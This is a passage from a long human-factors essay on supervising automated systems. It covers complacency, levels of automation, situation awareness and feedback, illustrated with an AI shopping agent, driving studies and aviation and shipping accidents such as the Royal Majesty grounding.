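In the original model, effort means moving the eyes and head, so counting the opening of a log as effort broadens the definition. But Eisma and colleagues mention experiments in which Fleetwood made people wait before each new dial came into view, and the delay affected how long they looked at the dials. Having to open and read a log would presumably have at least as much effect.

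Expectancy may be the most serious problem of the four. Senders noted that an observer can divide her attention rationally only after she has learned how fast each signal changes. If a process is hidden, she sees no change and will conclude that it needs almost no attention, so she will be following Senders's rule correctly when she ignores it. She also can't look more often as trouble approaches, as the students did, because nothing shows her that it is approaching.

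### Can it be right to check rarely?

In 2000, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the way researchers diagnosed complacency. If a system rarely fails and its supervisor has other work to do, her best strategy is to check it rarely, even though some failures will happen between checks. Missing one doesn't prove that she was complacent. To prove that, a researcher has to state how often an ideal supervisor would have checked and show that she checked less often.

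The flight simulation doesn't meet that standard, because Parasuraman and colleagues compared how many failures people caught, not how often they looked against how often they should have. The objection is also quite consistent with the finding that complacency disappeared when monitoring was the only task. A busy pilot steers less accurately while checking the gauges, whereas someone with nothing else to do loses almost nothing by looking. The objection is harder to reconcile with the results for people whose automation was constantly unreliable, since an ideal supervisor would presumably have learned to watch it closely.

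*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and identifies the best strategy. That strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. In data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should grow as people accumulate good experience with the automation. The paper therefore treats the result as inconsistent with complacency as the explanation for their poor monitoring.

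This verdict is mixed and depends heavily on the cost function. It seems odd that the best rate of checking should not depend on how often the system fails, and a different model could easily give a different answer. This rather supports Moray and Inagaki's demand that researchers state their optimum, since whether the same behaviour is wasteful or sensible can depend on the standard used. The gain in efficiency is also ambiguous, since practice may have improved monitoring simply by making steering easier.

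Drivers provide evidence that people can divide their attention well. Jokinen et al. (2021), in *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation*, built a model of a driver who keeps deciding whether to look at the road or at a task inside the car. The model estimates the value of attending to each, given what the driver believes about the risks. Its predictions matched how drivers in a simulator moved their gaze and how far they strayed in their lane.

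A driver may divide her attention as well as possible given what she believes about the risks, and those beliefs may still be wrong. Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, note that drivers may look away from the road more when a partly automated system is on. Whether that is complacency depends on how likely they are to be needed and how they could have known this. According to *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation*, there is little direct evidence on how trust in a system relates to how much people look at it, though trust might be expected to link their beliefs about the system to how much they look.

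People respond to information about a system's risk of error. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each chose between two uninhabited vehicles for 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half of them also saw whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, these students took longer to decide, reported a higher workload and rejected more of the wrong advice. It was rational for them to be more suspicious in those cases, but they also rejected more of the right advice, and overall they were no more accurate than the students who saw no confidence ratings.

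Moray and Inagaki are right about what it takes to prove complacency, and much of what looks like carelessness may be a reasonable division of attention, but not all of it is. The students with the dials changed how they checked them because of where the dials were, and people with consistently poor automation did not watch it as closely as they should have. People seem to adjust their checking in roughly the right direction, using whatever they can see, and to go wrong when what they see is a poor guide to the risk.

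### What a check is worth

The optimum can be worked out for the buyer. Suppose that her agent has finished choosing a washing machine and is about to pay. Checking the order is worth her time if:

p × q × L > cost of the check

Here p is the probability that the order contains a fault, q is the probability that she spots it if she checks, and L is the loss she avoids by spotting it. The figures in this example are all invented. Getting the wrong machine would mean 600 minutes for her of phoning the shop, waiting in for the courier and going to the launderette.

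If 2% of orders contain a fault and she would spot 60% of them, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 600 = 7.2 minutes, so a five-minute check is worthwhile. If only 0.5% of orders contain a fault, a check saves an average of 1.8 minutes, and she does better to skip it. She will then miss every fault, about one in 200 orders, without having been complacent.

If the agent doesn't show how it chose the machine, she has to search its log, which takes twice as long, and she is half as likely to find the fault. At a fault rate of 2%, the check now saves an average of 3.6 minutes but takes 10.

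| Situation | p | q | Worth of a check | Cost | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible process | 2% | 0.6 | 7.2 min | 5 min | Yes |
| Visible process, more reliable agent | 0.5% | 0.6 | 1.8 min | 5 min | No |
| Hidden process | 2% | 0.3 | 3.6 min | 10 min | No |

Checking is worthwhile once the fault rate exceeds about 1.4% for the visible process and about 5.6% for the hidden one. So a sensible buyer would start checking an opaque agent only at a fault rate about four times as high as for an agent whose work she could see.

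She is right to skip the check, but she still loses more time than she would if the process were visible. Without any checks, she loses an average of 12 minutes per order to faults (2% of 600). With the visible process, checking reduces this to 4.8 minutes and takes five minutes itself, for a total of 9.8. She therefore loses 2.2 more minutes per order with the hidden process, even if she responds to it perfectly. Telling her to be more vigilant would make matters worse, because checking the hidden process would bring her total to 18.4 minutes.

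She needs to know p to do this calculation, but in practice she has to estimate it from experience. Suppose she has checked 50 orders and found nothing wrong. If 2% of orders were faulty and she spotted 60% of the faults, the chance of that result would still be 55%. With the hidden process, where she spots only 30%, the chance is 74%. These figures hold only if she never finds out later about the faults she missed, which is true of a phone number passed to a stranger but not of a machine that won't fit under the counter. An opaque system therefore tends to look more reliable than it is, and a supervisor who trusts her own experience of it will check too little.

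This also means that the formula undervalues checks, at least early on. A check can catch a fault in the present order, but the buyer also learns something about p from it, which she can use to decide how closely to watch the next 50 orders. If she stops checking altogether, she may never find out that the agent has got worse. She could therefore benefit from checking some orders that the formula would have her skip, particularly after the agent has changed. An ideal supervisor would do this deliberately, whereas people often wait for a failure. After the first failure, their trust drops sharply and recovers only slowly.

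### When somebody else bears the loss

So far the buyer has both done the checks and lost the time when the agent made mistakes. Suppose instead that she is a landlady ordering the machine for a tenant, and that she can see the agent's workings and it gets 2% of orders wrong. If it buys the wrong machine, she spends 60 minutes fixing the mistake and the tenant loses the other 540 minutes. A check still saves the two of them 7.2 minutes on average, but it saves her only 0.02 × 0.6 × 60 = 0.72 minutes. If she considers only her own time, she will skip a five-minute check that she ought to make.

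Whether the landlady is complacent depends on whose interests the researcher counts. Her checking is sensible if only her own count, but she is checking too little if the tenant's count as well. The same conflict can arise when developers accept flawed code that other people will have to run. It is probably sharpest when an agent shares data, since it might give the tenant's phone number to three shops without harming the landlady.

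The obvious response is to make the supervisor answerable for the result. In one study, people who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. If the landlady had to compensate the tenant in full, her own loss would rise to 600 minutes, and the five-minute check would again be worth making.

But accountability doesn't make a hidden process easier to check. If the landlady had to spend ten minutes on a check that found only 30% of the faults, she would still do better to skip it and pay the compensation. She would start checking only if she lost more than about 1,670 minutes per fault, nearly three times the actual damage. A penalty that high would make her check, but the checks would take more time than they saved her and her tenant combined.

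## What happens to workload and situation awareness as more of a task is automated?

The buyer could avoid some of these problems by handing over less. An agent that only lists suitable washing machines leaves her more to do than one that picks a machine and pays for it, but she knows more about the purchase. Designers of aircraft, power plants and cars face the same choice. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied what a supervisor gains and loses as automation takes over more of a task.

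### Stages and levels

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described automation as a series of levels. At a low level, the computer offers the person options. Higher up, it picks one and carries it out unless the person vetoes it, and at the top it acts entirely on its own. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added four stages, based on how people process information: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. A machine can do a little or a lot at each stage.

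| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The agent searches the shops the buyer names | It decides where to search and what to collect |
| Analysing it | It puts prices and widths in a table | It ranks the machines by how well they suit her |
| Deciding | It suggests three machines | It picks one |
| Acting | It fills the basket, and she pays | It pays |

The degree of automation combines stages and levels. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree if it does more within a stage or extends to a later one. We can use this to order some systems, but not every pair, and it doesn't measure how much they differ. One agent might search and rank machines thoroughly but leave the choice to the buyer, while another does a cursory search and then suggests a machine. The first does more of the analysis and the second does more of the deciding, so neither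 is clearly more automated.

As the degree of automation rises, performance should improve and workload should fall, at least while the automation works. The person can then attend to something else, but if she does, she will know less about the automated task and do worse when the automation fails. Wickens and his colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

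### Taking over from an expert system

Endsley and Kiris published an early test in 1995, *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem, and had more control over the decisions in some conditions than in others. When the system failed, they had to decide for themselves. Decisions after the failure were slower where situation awareness had been low. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept, and intermediate levels of automation seemed to protect it best. Workload ratings did not differ reliably between the levels, so the people who lost awareness had not saved themselves much effort.

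Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. To choose a route, a person has to work out what the available information means for her goal. If she watches an expert system choose, she can read the same information without working out what it means. Passive processing should damage comprehension more than perception, and could do so even if the system hid nothing. Memory research offers some support, because people remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it.

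In a presentation on automation, Endsley divides the out-of-the-loop problem into difficulty detecting that the system has failed and difficulty understanding what state it is in. Complacency mostly affects detection. The 1995 experiment is about the second difficulty, which an alarm would not have solved, because someone who learns of a failure immediately still has to work out what state the system is in.

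The effects also depend on which part of the task is automated. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber compared several levels of automation in a control task. Having the machine carry out actions helped most while everything worked, but made it harder to recover from a failure. Automating the decisions lowered workload and raised situation awareness. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stay aware because they make the decisions, and it shows why one experiment can't settle the question.

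### Pooling the experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by each outcome. They treated conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. Then they used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed.

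Tau is 1 if every step up in automation brings a significant improvement, −1 if every step makes things worse, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. Suppose an experiment has three conditions, and the most automated one produces better results than the other two, which are tied. Two of the three possible pairs fit the predicted order and one is a tie, so tau is 0.82 with the usual correction for ties. The table gives the average tau across experiments. For workload ratings, a negative tau means people reported less workload with more automation.

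| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Results with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | 12 better, 3 no difference, 1 worse |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 3 little or no difference, 1 better |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |
| Performance on a second task | 8 | 0.29 | 3 better, 5 no difference |
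| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher |

All five averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but a large majority of the experiments agree only on performance in normal running. The results for performance after a breakdown (p = 0.03) and situation awareness (p = 0.049) were statistically significant, but the researchers tested only for effects in the predicted direction. Neither result would have passed the usual threshold of 0.05 in a test for effects in either direction. The evidence on workload is weaker still. The published p-value is 0.056, but the test statistic printed with it corresponds to about 0.11.

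Tau also doesn't measure how large an effect is. An experiment can score −1 whether people took one second or five minutes longer to recover. A small experiment may miss a real difference and score 0, so the method may understate how consistent the effects are.

Another problem with the situation awareness result is that only some of the experiments tested awareness directly, for example with SAGAT. In others, the researchers inferred a loss of awareness from errors such as following wrong advice, which is the circular reasoning that critics of the concept object to.

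### Where the costs seem to jump

Onnasch and her colleagues found a much steeper trade-off in the six experiments where the more automated condition crossed from analysing information into choosing an action. Tau rose from 0.51 to 0.68 for performance in normal running and fell from −0.34 to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They suggested that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation, and recommended that people stay involved in making decisions and carrying them out wherever recovering from a breakdown might matter. On this view, the buyer is much better off with an agent that ranks the machines than with one that chooses one for them.

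The recommendation is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments tested people after a breakdown. Both used students and came from a research group that included Onnasch and Manzey. In contrast, Endsley and Kaber found that awareness rose when the machine made the decisions.

The meta-analysis provides better grounds for doubting that a medium degree of automation gives the benefits without the costs. It found no level below which adding automation was free of risk. It also found no evidence that better displays reduced the trade-off, but it included too few experiments to rule this out.

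Even a steep trade-off doesn't mean that people should automate less. More automation is worthwhile if:

time saved per task > probability of failure × extra loss when it fails

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent that picks and pays saves the buyer 20 minutes per order compared with one that only ranks the machines. When it fails, she loses 400 minutes more than she would with the other agent, because she has to restart the comparison from the beginning. If it fails on 2% of orders, the extra loss averages 8 minutes per order, so she should still choose the more automated agent. If it fails on more than 5%, she should choose the other one. A failed recovery would do far more damage at a power plant, so the threshold there would be much lower. A designer making this calculation needs to know how much worse recovery gets, in minutes or money, which a correlation between rankings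 doesn't show.

### Does it hold for experts?

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that nearly all of this evidence came from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone else, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their own expertise. With more automation, performance in normal running was better in one of the four experiments, worse in another and no different in the other two. Only one of the four had tested people after a breakdown, and it showed no effect of more automation.

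That last experiment appears to be the 2005 simulation in which far fewer air traffic controllers noticed a conflict after their warning device failed. The comparison included only 20 controllers and had a p-value of 0.14, so it counted as a tie under the ranking method. Two of the other experiments were even smaller, one with six participants and one with three per condition. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that these studies don't support the lumberjack effect, but the studies are also only weak evidence against it.

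They also doubted that levels of automation help anyone design a system. Several airlines had written explicit levels into their policies and then dropped them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer in ways that can't be ranked by level. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. These complaints about the scale are reasonable, but people could still find it harder to recover when a more automated system fails, even if nobody can rank those systems neatly.

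Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), with expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, once by hand and three times with a computerised procedure system at increasing degrees of automation. In each scenario, a valve failed to close. The crews handled the fault no worse with more automation, and their situation awareness improved by the experimenters' measure. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems."

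Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not made the automation under study fail. The valve that failed was part of the plant, and the automation was the procedure system, which kept working throughout. A proper test would have switched that system off or had it suggest a wrong step. While an aid for managing faults is working, it might well help operators more if it does more of the task.

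Jamieson and Skraaning have since argued that real automation often fails because something it depends on, such as a sensor, is faulty, while the automation works as designed. This is true, and it makes their experiment more relevant than the reply suggests. But the experiment doesn't show how crews would cope if the procedure system itself failed, which is the situation the lumberjack effect concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning also seem to have changed how they classify the experiment. Their 2018 paper lists what looks like the same experiment under performance in normal running, while the 2020 paper treats it as performance under failure and reports no measure of normal running. Without that measure, the experiment can't show a trade-off between the two.

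The measure of awareness is also weak. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators may also have worked out what had happened by the end of a scenario, so a good score is poor evidence of what they knew when the valve stuck.

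The experiment was also small. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than one standard deviation, so a moderate decline in performance could easily have gone unnoticed. And because every scenario involved a stuck valve, the crews were probably watching for one after the first scenario.

The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed these ratings too quickly. The ratings deserve some weight because the operators know the work well. But experts can be wrong about how they behave with automation, as were the pilots who shut down an engine after a false alert and later insisted that they would never do so.

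Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that there is very little evidence for the trade-off among experts doing realistic work, and that designers of systems for such work shouldn't treat the meta-analysis as a forecast. They haven't shown that the trade-off is absent. Wickens and colleagues found serious faults in the nuclear experiment, but those faults aren't evidence for the trade-off, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open. Accident reports do describe experienced crews who lost track of what their automation was doing, but they don't show how often the same crews would have failed with less automation.

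### A test on the road

Partly automated cars raise this question for many more people. These cars steer and control their speed under certain conditions, while the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared partly automated driving with manual driving. About half of the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

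On average, automation did not reduce drivers' workload. The difference was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.15, which rules out anything but a small effect in either direction. Results varied with the kind of measure. Bodily signals showed no change. Workload ratings were lower with automation, but not significantly. Performance on a second task suggested that workload was slightly higher with automation, by 0.13 standard deviations.

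Nearly all of those second-task results came from a test in which the driver responds to a light, sound or vibration every three to five seconds. Vasta and Biondi caution that slow responses don't always mean a high workload, because a driver with too little to do may drift off and respond slowly to everything. Researchers therefore need other measures to tell whether a driver who responds slowly is busy or bored.

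In the five studies that gave drivers another task in both modes, they rated manual driving as clearly more demanding than automated driving, by 0.58 standard deviations. In the twelve studies without another task, the ratings did not differ significantly. Perhaps automation frees some mental capacity, but drivers notice it only when they have another task to use it on.

The results on where drivers looked were clearer. With the automation on, drivers looked less at the road and mirrors and more at everything else, a difference of 0.51 standard deviations. Some of this might be sensible, since a supervisor has reason to check the instrument panel, but drivers also looked more at things that were neither the road nor the panel, by 0.40 standard deviations. Vasta and Biondi found signs that selective publication had inflated the results on workload and other activities, but found none for where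 drivers looked.

The evidence that drivers do more other things, such as using a phone, when the automation is on is weaker. The overall increase was 0.28 standard deviations, but most of it came from three groups of drivers in simulators, where the increase was 0.76. On real roads it was 0.11 and not significant. In most of the studies a researcher was present, which may have discouraged drivers from picking up their phones. Experience may also matter, because in two studies only drivers who were used to such systems showed the increase. A test of novices could therefore understate how large the problem later becomes.

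The meta-analysis shows that people can pay less attention to a task without any measurable reduction in workload. The studies compare partly automated driving with manual driving, so they can't show what happens at each further degree of automation. The meta-analysis also doesn't cover how well drivers recover when the system fails.

### Why low workload can be a warning sign

Vasta and Biondi propose that drivers regulate their own workload. A driver who finds the traffic difficult turns off the radio, and one who is bored at a red light picks up her phone. When automation leaves drivers with too little to do, they take on other activities until they are comfortably occupied. Their total workload then stays about the same, but less of it comes from driving.

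This would account for both of their main results, but it is hard to test with averages. Average workload would not fall if drivers compensated successfully or if automation never reduced it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure workload from minute to minute and see whether it dips before drivers look away. The few studies that followed drivers over time have conflicting results on whether workload rises or falls. So the idea that low workload leads drivers to look away is still a hypothesis.

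Even if that hypothesis is wrong, there is reason to be suspicious of low workload, because workload measures reflect what a person is doing, which may not be what her job requires. Watching for rare signals is hard work, so a supervisor who is supposed to be doing it but reports almost no workload may well have stopped checking.

A low workload before a failure can also become an excessive one afterwards, as Bainbridge argued. Suppose two supervisors each have 100 units of mental capacity, and taking over a failed system requires 80. Before the failure, the first used 40 units to follow the process, while the second used 10 to glance at it now and then. After the failure, the first needs 5 units to catch up, for a total of 85. The second needs 35 to work out what has happened, for a total of 115, which exceeds the supervisor's capacity.

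| | Workload before the failure | Workload during the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Has been following the process | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% | (80 + 5) ÷ 100 = 85% |
| Has glanced at it now and then | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% | (80 + 35) ÷ 100 = 115% |

These invented numbers show how an average can mislead. If the takeover takes up one minute in every hundred, the first supervisor's average workload is about 40% and the second's is about 11%. A designer who compared only the averages would prefer the second arrangement, in which the supervisor is overloaded during the one minute when she is needed.

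## What happens when supervisors cannot see a system's processes or where its data comes from and goes?

How much a supervisor has to catch up on during a takeover depends partly on what the system displayed beforehand. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the psychologist Donald Norman argued that the accidents critics blamed on too much automation were due to automatic equipment giving people too little feedback.

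### Norman's silent autopilot

In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power, which would have turned the plane to the right. The autopilot corrected for this until it no longer could. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the plane dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Bainbridge had described automation camouflaging failures in the same way in industrial plants.

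Norman also describes a fuel leak that made one wing lighter than the other. The autopilot kept the plane level by gradually turning the control wheel. The flight engineer noticed that fuel was dropping in a tank that wasn't supposed to be feeding the engines. He didn't know why, but he mentioned it. The captain then saw that the wheel was turned to the right. When the crew switched off the autopilot, the plane tended to roll.

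Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer instead of the autopilot. As the first officer turned the wheel further and further, he would probably have mentioned it, and the whole crew would have started looking for the reason. For the captain, both arrangements are a kind of automation, since someone or something else is flying the plane, but a colleague, unlike the autopilot, comments on what is happening.

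Norman also uses a 1979 crash to show that a crew can be out of the loop without any automation. A small airliner was landing on Cape Cod when the first officer told the captain that they were too low and got no answer. This did not worry him much because the captain, who was also the president of the airline and had just hired him, hardly ever answered. In fact the captain was incapacitated, and possibly already dead. But the case also weakens Norman's thought experiment, because here it was a person who gave no feedback. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the planes crashed in the simulation.

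The crew of the leaking plane did have the information they needed, because any of them could have seen the wheel turning. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, and the flight engineer also failed to notice the wheel turning, even though he had read the accident report. So a designer can't answer Norman's objection by pointing out that the evidence was somewhere in the cockpit.

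Norman thought designers left out feedback because the automation works without it. A designer asked to build a device that keeps a plane level has finished the job when the plane stays level. He said he didn't know how to fix this. Cockpits already had too many alarms that went off at a single fixed threshold, and a system that reported everything would be as irritating as a back-seat driver. A programmer could easily add a warning for unbalanced fuel, but the next problem would involve some other system. He thought the automation of his day had the worst possible level of intelligence, and that either less or more would be an improvement, because it could take over the work but couldn't handle every abnormality or recognise what was worth reporting.

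In both of the flights with an autopilot, the crew could have acted earlier if something had drawn their attention to the growing correction, so the argument is convincing about detection. It applies less well to skills that fade without practice, or to Endsley and Kiris's suggestion that people lose track because they are watching passively, which could happen even with excellent feedback. Norman himself described the danger a little differently in a later essay on automated cars, writing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors come to expect it to work and become complacent. Complacent supervisors might well ignore the feedback too.

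### Pilots and the flight computer

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied the problem in the Boeing 737-300, whose flight management system can fly most of a route by itself. Pilots can type in a whole flight path or dial in a single speed, heading or altitude. They also select a mode, which determines what the system controls and how. The system changes modes by itself too, for instance when the plane reaches its target altitude. Pilots have mode awareness if they know which modes are active and can anticipate what the system will do next. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something the crew didn't expect.

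Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, first asked the 737-300 pilots of one airline to describe times when the automation had surprised them. Of the 887 pilots who received the questionnaire, 135 replied. In 28 reports, the system had changed modes without a command. Most often, it had dropped the vertical speed the pilot had selected after a steep climb or descent took the plane's speed outside the target range.

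Other surprises came from data flows inside the system. A lower speed entered on the computer's cruise page doesn't carry over to the descent page. If a pilot assumes that it does, the plane can speed up at the start of the descent when he expects it to slow down. One crew's plane didn't begin its descent at the planned point. Air traffic control had kept them at 29,000 feet, but they had never changed the cruise altitude of 31,000 feet in the computer. By the time they worked this out, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots.

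A survey like this shows what kinds of surprise occur but not how often, because pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. Sarter and Woods therefore built the reported problems into a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty airline pilots each flew it for about an hour. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in such cockpits, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each pilot did and asked questions at quiet moments.

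Fewer than six of the pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse on less common tasks.

| Task | Result for the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 left out a necessary step |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 predicted both, 12 one and 3 neither |
| Get out of the automatic approach mode | 3 knew all three ways, 3 knew two, 7 knew none, and 7 named at least one that works and one that doesn't |
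| Say when the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |

The 16 pilots left out the step of disconnecting the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward to takeoff thrust, so if a pilot only pulls them back, they move forward again. When asked directly, three of the 16 realised that they had forgotten it. One of the four who got it right didn't know why the step was needed.

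During the final descent, the observer switched off the glideslope, the radio signal that marks the ideal path to the runway. The only sign of this on the main display was that some indicators disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though they were looking straight at the display. A missing indicator is a poor cue, and an agent that silently skipped a step would give the buyer a similarly poor cue.

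Sarter and Woods blame both weak feedback and gaps in the pilots' understanding of the system. The two make each other worse, because a pilot who can't see what the system is doing has little chance to correct his mistaken ideas about it. He can also stick to a few familiar modes and so never find out what he is missing. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The percentages are not failure rates for real flights, since Sarter and Woods picked tasks they already knew to be troublesome. Several questions also tested whether pilots could recite how the system works, and a pilot who can't predict an indication may still understand it when it appears. Everyone used the same displays, so the study can't show how many errors better feedback would have prevented, and better training might also have prevented some.

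Mumaw (2000) presented a later study in which 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a similar route in a simulator with an eye tracker. He wanted to know whether monitoring fails because pilots scan the instruments badly or because they don't know what to expect from the system. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) reported that pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode indications, and often failed to notice automatic mode changes. When pilots did look at a mode indication, they didn't always work out what it meant for the flight.

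### The Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket with 1,509 people on board. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston and was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

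The ship's autopilot followed a programmed track and corrected for wind and current using positions from a GPS receiver. According to an NTSB summary (1997), the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known position and the ship's heading and speed. This estimate left out the effects of wind and current, which pushed the ship off its track by an average of about half a mile an hour over the next 33 hours or so, too slowly for anyone on board to feel.

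The receiver had detected the loss of the satellites and signalled it in four ways:

- It chirped like a wristwatch alarm for one second.
- It displayed the abbreviations "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches wide, and kept them there.
- It changed a marker in the data it sent out from "valid" to "invalid".
- It closed a switch that could have set off a separate alarm, but nobody had connected one.

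STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to respond to the marker. The company had assumed that data labelled as GPS would always come from satellites, and that a receiver without a satellite position would leave the position blank or stop transmitting. Raytheon, which made the receiver, also used the GPS label for estimated positions and relied on the marker to distinguish them. As a result, the autopilot treated estimated positions as satellite positions.

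As a safeguard, the autopilot made its own estimate of the ship's position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now also estimating from the ship's heading and speed, so the two estimates matched while the ship drifted away from both. A second receiver on the bridge used Loran-C, a network of radio stations on land, and was still working properly, but the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time and couldn't compare the two.

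The officers therefore saw a radar map with the ship exactly on its track. To discover the problem from their instruments, they would have had to notice two abbreviations on a small screen and infer that the autopilot was steering by estimates that ignored the drift. They all knew what the abbreviations meant, but none of them recalled seeing them on that voyage. Their experience may also have misled them, because when the GPS had failed before, the map had usually jumped about and the autopilot's alarm had gone off. This time the map moved smoothly and there was no alarm.

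The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a paper chart. But they took the position from the GPS, which the autopilot was also using, so the chart would agree with the map even if the GPS was wrong. In the buyer's calculation, q is the chance of spotting a fault if she checks, and for the officers it was close to zero. The buyer would make the same mistake if she checked the washing machine's width by reading the agent's own summary.

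Comparing the GPS with the Loran-C would have been a real check and would have taken little time. The chief officer testified that he did this at 17:00 and 18:00 and found the positions only about a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with how far off course the ship must have been by then. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, said it wasn't his practice to use the Loran-C to check the GPS.

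There were also signs outside the ship. At about 18:45, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by sight, but he accepted it as the right one. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. Later that evening, the lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He also told the captain that he had seen the next buoy in the traffic lanes, although he hadn't. He explained afterwards that the GPS showed the ship on track, and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy.

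This is a particularly stubborn form of automation bias. The missing buoy was evidence against the GPS, but the second officer used the GPS to explain away the buoy's absence, and the captain relied on his answer. The captain had asked about the buoys several times, which was a sensible way to check the ship's position, but the answers were partly based on the display he was trying to check.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, the second officer's failure to act on the signs, the company's poor training, and the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. This seems fair. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, an ideal supervisor would have compared the two receivers fairly often, because the comparison takes seconds and there were 1,509 people on board. The case for calling the officers complacent is therefore stronger than it is for most participants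 in laboratory studies. But an alarm connected to the receiver's switch could have alerted them on the first day. The autopilot's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that works faultlessly, and suggested automating the supervision as the next stage.

The crew had unintentionally disabled another safeguard. The ship's depth sounder had a shallow-water alarm, which the officers normally set to go off with less than 3 metres of water beneath the keel. After the accident, investigators found the alarm set to zero, the setting used in harbour to stop it from sounding continuously. At the usual setting, it should have gone off during the hour before the grounding.

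### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

The officers of the Royal Majesty could have understood the warning if they had seen it, but nobody had taught the pilots of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 the meaning of a strange reading that they saw, or could have seen. Their Boeing 737-800 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway while approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, killing nine people, including all three pilots in the cockpit.

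The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport* (2010) explains that the plane had two radio altimeters, which measure its height above the ground. The left one read −8 feet. The altimeter system didn't flag this as an error, so the plane didn't switch to the other altimeter. AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say* gives the plane's actual height as 1,950 feet when the altimeter showed it nearly on the ground.

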